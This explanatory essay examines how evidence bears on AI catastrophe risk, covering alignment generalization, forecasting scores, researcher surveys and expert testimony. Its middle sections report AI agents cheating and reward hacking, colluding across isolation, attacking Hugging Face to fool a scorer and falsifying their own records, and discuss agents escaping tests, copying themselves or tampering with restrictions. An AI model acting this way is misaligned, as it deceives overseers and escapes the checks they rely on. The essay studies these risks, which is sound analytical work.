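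Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a 0.8% rate, an agent with a hundred independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

### Whether good conduct carries over

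Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so much depends on whether good conduct carries over to situations outside the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories of AI systems behaving well, and on documents about the company's statement of how Claude should act, also helped.

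For comparison, the researchers also trained a model more narrowly, on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but its results in separate audits didn't, so a good test score alone would have been poor evidence that the lesson had spread. The results from the model that had learned to give advice count against the view that good conduct never carries over.

Seven months later, the same company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic overall. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can generalize broadly, while Lindsey was describing what often happens.

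To learn which side the evidence favours, optimists and pessimists would each have to predict how often the training will succeed. They could agree on ten kinds of situation that nobody had used in developing the training, and count a success wherever it at least halved misconduct. If optimists predicted seven or more successes and pessimists three or fewer, the results could contradict either prediction.

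### What the Hugging Face break-in tested

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 when they were supposed to be doing hacking exercises. Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat on the exercises. Some 700 of them joined the attack.

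OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had worked out a general method for producing the answers themselves. But the agents had also wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating. In their written reasoning, they most often said they were joining the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of what they were doing. The cases the investigators saw were small, obvious trials, but people review the same records.

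OpenAI's explanation, in its technical report, was that earlier training had taught the models to cheat. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* describes one case from the report in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software, but copied a hidden original instead and was rewarded for it. The exercises added to the pressure to cheat. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

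The evidence about motive has gaps. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to a week, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The investigators also used AI models to analyse the material, and Wijk called that analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Højmark and colleagues warn more generally that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does.

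In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander says he thinks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he helped write, predicted this. The scenario argued that once companies trained models to carry out long tasks, the models would acquire goals based on succeeding at those tasks. By Alexander's account, many critics thought instead that language models only imitate people, and would be nice if told to imitate someone nice. Hundreds of agents working to fool a scorer are much less probable on the critics' view than on his, so the incident counts against their view.

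The July incident hardly counts against Barnett and colleagues. In the essay where they accused Yudkowsky and Soares of having an untestable theory, they also named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks from AI, because existing systems already did it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done. By July, then, both sides should have expected more such incidents, so the mere fact that another one happened was not a severe test of either side's view.

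The scale of the Hugging Face attack was new. Cotra (2026) takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she lists five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation: how many agents took part, how much they communicated, what they were after, how readily some gave up their own tasks to help the group, and how hard they tried to falsify records. An event that surprised both sides is evidence for the pessimists only if the optimists would have thought it even less likely.

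This seems to have been true of at least one optimist. In *It's worse*, the economist Gans (2026) recalls arguing that people should wait for evidence of harm before acting. After reading the investigators' report, he wrote that the moment had come "much faster than I imagined". But his earlier position set no threshold for that evidence, so another optimist could read about the same events and stay calm. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares such incidents to crash tests of cars without seat belts or airbags, which would destroy many dummies and prove little about cars on the road. The comparison is partly fair, because OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards so that the models could do the exercises, but the models, unlike a car in a crash test, did not stay inside the test environment.

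In a new forecast, Cotra says she thinks that within six months of late August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of secretly keeping copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Because the forecast is about what agents could do, finding no such copies by late February 2027 wouldn't refute it. To test it, someone would have to specify a trial, such as asking agents to stay hidden from a company's security staff in a sealed copy of its systems, and the success rate that would count as being capable. Her remark that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover can't be tested even this way, because nobody has a way to measure progress toward a takeover.

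### "Alien" or "human" drives

The incident might have helped settle a dispute about what kind of aims training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares use a list of misconduct by real models to support a theory of "alien drives", in which AI systems steer towards strange ends that mostly, but not entirely, overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, so the list fits a "human drives" theory better. They argue that xAI's Grok, for instance, was echoing the antisemitism of a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler".

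The two sides could both be right, because they are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, while the other side compares it with the human theory. Suppose that misconduct of this kind had a 60% chance of appearing under either the alien or the human theory, and a 10% chance if niceness were easy. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of 6, but would not help decide between alien and human drives.

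Each side also has an account of training that could have produced predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced a love of ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison is misleading, because evolution can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They compare training to a child's upbringing and argue that "You do get what you train for." A person raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too.

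o3's developers intended to make a helpful model, but the training rewarded whatever the grader approved. When a late version broke its promise in order to please the grader, Barnett and colleagues could say that it had learned exactly what the training rewarded, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it had learned something its developers didn't want. Neither side had said beforehand whether "what you train for" meant what the developers intended or what the training rewarded.

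The July transcripts can likewise be cited for either theory. Cotra writes that agents pressed one another to accept sacrifices "in a very human way", which supports the human theory. Yet the sacrifices were meant to fool an automatic scorer, and few people would give up anything for that. Word choice can also affect how readers interpret the evidence. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, discusses a popular retelling of the incident in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell. Anil Seth, who writes on consciousness, agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to this language. Describing the agents as civilizations inclines readers to accept that their drives are human.

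A fair test would need a situation where the theories make different predictions. Researchers could, for example, let a model find out that a score no longer matters to anyone and that chasing it will spoil the user's work. A model whose aims resemble those of a person who cheats to get ahead should usually stop chasing the score, while a model that values the score itself should often continue. Each side would have to write down how often it expects the model to continue before the experiment, and accept the situation as a fair example of what its theory covers.

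### The link that may have no safe test

All of these tests use systems that people can still correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is moving from such systems to one that nobody can correct, because safety methods must then work on the first try.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp step. They describe a continuum from agents with no power to agents that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch it off but it couldn't conquer humanity. In their view, AI systems would also pass through this middle range, resisting control in some circumstances but not others, and people could watch for problems and fix them.

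If progress is gradual, developers will get more chances to learn, but a system that behaves well only because someone can stop it would pass every test until nobody can stop it. Researchers could give the system a fake opportunity to take control. This test works only if the system can't tell that the opportunity is fake, and models have already recognised simpler tests as tests. A real opportunity would show whether the system behaves well when nobody can stop it, but the people running the test might not be able to undo the result.

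A mathematical model might help test claims about extinction before any catastrophe, as engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain. They start from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version says that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. Even if it is, it implies actual extinction only if some system can pursue a goal that hard.

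Their own example illustrates the method. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob objects that the rocket is pointed at where the Moon is now, that the Moon will move, and that the rocket is too slow to get there first. A model can be wrong about many things and still help to judge Bob's objection, but it has to include the Moon's motion. A model with a fixed Moon would predict a landing without testing his objection.

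Kovarik and colleagues do the same for an argument about a powerful AI agent. Each step in the argument requires something of the model.

| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic building blocks | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
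| A badly specified goal gives the agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | A world where the agent can alter or dismantle nearly anything | A virtual meeting place full of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which boats can crash |
| Restrictions on the agent fail | At least one way around them | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

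The last step covers four ways an agent could get around a restriction. The agent could act through people or other agents, copy itself, tamper with whatever enforces the restriction, or use something about the world that the designer didn't know. Whatever the argument, the model's builders must also have seriously tried to represent reality.

The other conditions are hard to meet because a rigorous proof also requires a model simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to work out the agent's nearly best strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly best. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker. But every item in the table makes the model more complicated, and the real world, which contains all of them, is far too complicated to solve. Experiments are the alternative, but they may require building ever more powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is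 real. The paper therefore suggests that present scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues show that several requirements are in tension with the need for a solvable model, but they don't prove that no one could satisfy them all. Alice and Bob would also be stuck without calculus, but only until someone invented it. They also suggest a more modest approach, which is to divide the question into parts simple enough to study separately.

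*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) describes a sequence of seven steps: a hazardous use or failure of AI, effects in the real world, the spread of those effects on a large scale, failed attempts to stop them, a catastrophe for civilization, failure to preserve or recover what people need, and a permanent outcome. Each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction.

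Sienicki and Sienicki propose studying conditional quantities instead. One is the gap between AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences and the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. Another is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss if a catastrophe happens. They admit that there are no agreed units for measuring either side of the gap. They also point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

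The early steps are easier to measure, including how often agents that misbehave in a test affect anything outside it and how long people take to notice. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and according to Alexander, OpenAI seems to have learned only several days later that its own agents were responsible. If companies published how long detection took for every serious incident, optimists could predict that the delays would shrink as agents improved, and pessimists that they would grow. The July incident provides no such figure for the later steps because Hugging Face contained the attack.

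## What a stated probability commits its author to

Experiments on current models cover only the early steps of the argument for catastrophe. Nobody has a tested way to turn their results into a probability for the whole argument, but many people state one anyway. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Anyone who states such a number commits to how surprised they should be by each outcome, but this commitment is very loose for a rare catastrophe.

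### How to score a forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a 10% forecast is compatible with a single event happening or not happening. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

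The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised a score that also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is how two forecasts of an AI catastrophe within ten years would score.

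| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Nobody could calculate forecasters' Brier scores after extinction. After a decade without a catastrophe, a forecaster who had put the risk at 10% would score about 0.01 worse than one who had said 1%. On an ordinary question, such as who will win an election, giving the eventual outcome a 60% chance instead of 70% worsens the score by 0.07. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of catastrophe tenfold and more than make up for it with a slightly better forecast of one election.

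### What a quiet decade is worth

Bayes's rule gives much the same result. The likelihood ratio for a quiet decade, comparing the higher forecast with the lower one, is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Ten quiet years therefore reduce the higher forecast's chance of being right only from 50% to 48%. If the risk is the same every year (a constant hazard), the ratio for one quiet year is about 0.99, and it would take some 230 quiet years to reduce that chance from 50% to 10%.

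Even this probably overstates how informative the early years are. Most people who fear AI think the danger depends on how capable the systems become, so they assign little of a ten-year risk to the first few years. If both forecasters assign all of their risk to the second half of the decade, the ratio for five quiet years is exactly 1.

Bolder forecasts are easier to test. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Suppose a reader starts with even odds between his forecast and a steady risk of 1% per decade. After three years with no extinction, regulation or coordinated slowdown, the reader should give his forecast a probability of about 23%. If governments do regulate, the forecast no longer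 applies, and survival would not count against it. The same note gives the estimate of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as about 50% with no time span, so no number of years without extinction could contradict it.

A forecast's deadline can also change when other people repeat it. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was for the next decade, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 implies only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

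### Whether survival is evidence at all

The calculation seems to have a flaw. If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be around to count the years, so anyone counting them will find that humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. (The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could look back on.) For events certain to extinguish humanity, they thought the historical record should give us no confidence. On that view, a quiet decade has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 0.91.

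In one of their examples, a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive, and a 45% chance of an eruption that kills everyone. Survivors looking back should expect to find eruptions in 5 of every 55 periods, or one in eleven, but the true rate is 5.5 times that.

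The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this gets the inference backwards. The example starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors will find, but survivors have to infer the rate from what they find. If eruptions were that common and that deadly, humanity would have a 55% chance of surviving one period and about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. A long history of survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) shows that this evidence exactly cancels the correction the example seemed to call for.

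The algebra is short. Let *p* be the unknown chance of an eruption in each period and *q* the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular record with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all survived, is

(*pq*)^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = *q*^*k* × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The factor *q*^*k* doesn't depend on *p*, so it doesn't affect which value of *p* makes the record most probable. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that lands heads *k* times in *n* flips, so that value is *k*/*n*. Survivors who find eruptions in one period out of eleven should estimate a rate of one in eleven.

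Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth throughout. She could have seen humanity go extinct, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she can treat the record like a series of coin flips. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about volcanoes. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt.

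Some selection effects of this kind are real. If David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns nothing from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were bad for the heart. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Thomas argues that we should not assume our own case is like the first. His argument rests on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, and he expects others to dispute that principle.

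This disagreement makes little difference for AI. A quiet decade has a ratio of 0.91 if Thomas is right and 1 if the strongest version of the shadow argument is right, so it offers little reassurance in either case. The shadow argument also applies only to extinction, because people would still be alive to observe a permanent AI takeover that spared them.

### What surveys of researchers have found

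Because the record offers so little evidence, many people turn to expert opinion. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. When asked a general version of the question, with no mechanism or deadline specified, respondents gave an AI catastrophe a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

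AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the fullest news account, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The researchers removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The median answer to the general wording of the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Pooling all three wordings gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

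The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them say 10% or more. In 2023 the share who did so was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, and the mean has since risen by only about two points. The answers are also old, since the researchers replied nineteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The survey is a poor guide to what insiders think, because the labs now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

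Other surveys measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly with these. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions and judged that, with business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. But the examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. In an October 2026 poll of 103 published researchers, 30% thought it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a "major risk" to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but those terms can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

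Someone can give a high estimate of extinction risk, such as 10%, and still worry more about another problem, such as disinformation. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

### What wording and silence can do to the numbers

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. The form of the question also affected the answers. People asked to name a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while people asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years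 away.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI as nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that this undermines her results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that a researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. This is a good reason to think the 5% wasn't a slip, but it doesn't show whether people estimate better in percentages or in odds. Grace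 also says the forecasts are rough.

Survey results are also uncertain because some people don't reply. Suppose a tenth of the invited researchers answer, and 51% of those give a probability of at least 10%. Based on these answers alone, the share of *all* the invited researchers who would say the same could be anything from 5% to 95%. Narrowing this range requires evidence about who didn't reply.

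Grace has some evidence against selection bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote. Their median was also 5%. That makes it hard to attribute the result to worried activists, but it also means that part of the evidence comes from people who had barely considered the matter.

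The selection may start earlier, when people choose a career. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, which makes them more inclined to think it could end the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may instead include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, since someone who expects AI to be immensely powerful has reason to hope for great benefits and fear great harm. In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

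### Whether a good record earns trust on the last question

Another approach is to ask people with a proven forecasting record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on questions such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the results on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

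| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers had offered money for persuading others, and hardly anyone moved.

The two groups' records on nearer questions give little reason to trust one more than the other on extinction. In 2025 the Institute checked the forecasts that had come due. The groups had been about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

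Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern when he scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd expected faster progress than most but also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

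AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than experts expected. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI.

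Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because past research had found that trained generalists forecast better than specialists. The record since then suggests that specialists have forecast the pace of AI better. But someone who was wrong about the pace of AI isn't necessarily as wrong about extinction, which requires AI both to become extremely powerful and then to destroy humanity. Suppose a superforecaster reached an estimate of 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Becoming certain of powerful AI would only double the estimate, to 0.76%. To reach the experts' 3% this way, the superforecaster must have started with less than a 13% chance of powerful AI this century. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore probably comes from disagreement about what such a system would do.

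The Institute also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two camps closer. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people, half of them worried (a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100) and half sceptical (0.12%). One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would close the gap by only about 5%, or about one of the twenty percentage points between them.

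Forecasts about the near future also depend on exact wording. In the Institute's mid-2026 survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

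Narayanan and Kapoor think that no record, however long, could expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that forecaster misstates only one in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. The Brier score squares this error, which makes it even smaller. Each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts to give the accurate one a 95% chance of scoring better.

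That figure is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, most of them not rare, and luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. But it is hard to find 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this better with a brilliant forecaster of elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the announcement on the strength of the election forecasts.

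### Whether governments should act on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no cases similar to AI catastrophe. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, which works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. That leaves the third, personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements of AI risk differ by factors of a hundred or more.

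Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government has to be able to explain its restrictions to the people they affect. If it bans the free release of AI models, for instance, it owes the developers a better reason than someone's intuitive estimate. Such estimates are also a poor way to communicate. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

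Grace's reply, in AI Impacts' defence of the survey, is that governments are guessing about the future whatever they do, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be in charge. A simple calculation makes the unstated guess visible. A policy pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above

break-even probability = cost of the policy ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss in a catastrophe)

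Suppose a policy costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the policy would reduce the risk by a tenth. The policy then breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if nobody says so. The government doesn't need a precise figure, since 3% and 12% lead to the same decision, but it does need to know whether the risk is above or below 1%. The experts' median and the superforecasters' median fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

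This rebuts the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't support any particular estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the formula breaks down if people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, because any probability above zero then justifies any sacrifice. They would rather governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

But they don't apply their doubts evenly. They examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it, because, they say, only high estimates are being used to restrict people's freedom. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be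 high.

Another reader pointed out that a p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do, while a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Better forecasting wouldn't solve this problem. Someone might put the chance of death by asteroid near zero because they trust astronomers to spot an asteroid and engineers to deflect it. Cancelling the deflection programme because of that estimate would be a mistake. Similarly, a person who gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance because they expect strict safety rules has given no reason to do without the rules.

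## What an insider's word can show

Surveys count every researcher's answer equally, whether or not that person has ever worked with an unreleased model. Listeners tend to give more weight to a warning from inside a lab. How much more it deserves depends on four questions about the speaker:

- Access: what has the speaker seen that the listener can't see?
- Competence: how good is the speaker at answering this kind of question?
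- Sincerity: does the speaker believe the warning?
- Independence: does the speaker add anything to what other witnesses have already said?

### Why sincerity is not enough

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), describes someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a person nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. Believing the speaker seems reasonable until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The speaker might be sincere and know a lot about cars, but can't see the ones going past.

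Access also varies within a lab, so the word "insider" is only a rough guide to what someone has seen. A researcher who ran the safety tests on an unreleased model knows the results, but a recruiter there may know no more about them than a newspaper reader does.

Competence is just as specific. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. People who train models learn how data, computing power and rewards shape a system's behaviour. A forecast of AI catastrophe also depends on things they don't learn from that work, such as how governments would react, whether rival companies would cooperate, and whether a damaged society could recover.

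Some insiders admit that their own field surprises them. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 request to the US government, the Google scientist Stephanie Chan wrote that AI's speed had repeatedly surprised her, even as she kept updating her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do, and still called the recent pace a shock. Their mistakes are a reason to be cautious about any insider's predicted dates, but they don't support sceptics, because both had expected slower progress.

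Sincerity matters much more for some claims than for others. If a listener is certain that an employee honestly believes AI will end in catastrophe, the likelihood ratio depends on how often people in that job would come to believe this if catastrophe were coming, and how often they would if it were not. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the ratio would be 1.5, and no further proof of honesty could raise it. But an employee who says "my contract forbids me to criticise the company" is unlikely to be honestly mistaken, so evidence that the employee is sincere is nearly as good as evidence that the claim is true.

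### How a layperson can judge an expert

Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and all five apply to a dispute about AI.

| Evidence | How it could help | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One may answer objections that the other can't | Practised speakers can sound better informed than they are |
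| Agreement from other experts | Several people may have checked the claim | They may be repeating one another |
| Credentials and ratings | A senior post shows that a lab values someone's work | The work may have little to do with the forecast |
| Interests and biases | Only one of the two may have a reason to shade the truth | A whole field may share the same bias |
| Past record | Earlier predictions may have come true | The predictions may have been about easier questions |

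The novice usually can't check the technical claims in the experts' arguments, but Goldman thinks the debate may still provide indirect evidence. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more about the subject. He calls this inference delicate because coaching can also make a witness quick and smooth.

He thinks past records may be the best evidence. Most people can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something the rest of us don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, since there are too many possible repairs for luck to explain the success.

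An insider can build a track record of predicting what next year's models will be able to do, but not of predicting extinction. Even a long published record has to be interpreted. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines the past claims of one prominent pessimist and argues that nobody in the early 2000s had good reason to be very confident that AI ability would leap suddenly. After readers objected to another of the essay's examples, its author said he would add caveats to it or remove it.

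*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about this whole approach, though it agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves. People weighing warnings about AI have an easier task, because they often need to decide only whether a warning should change their estimate of the risk slightly or a lot.

### When the reasons are public

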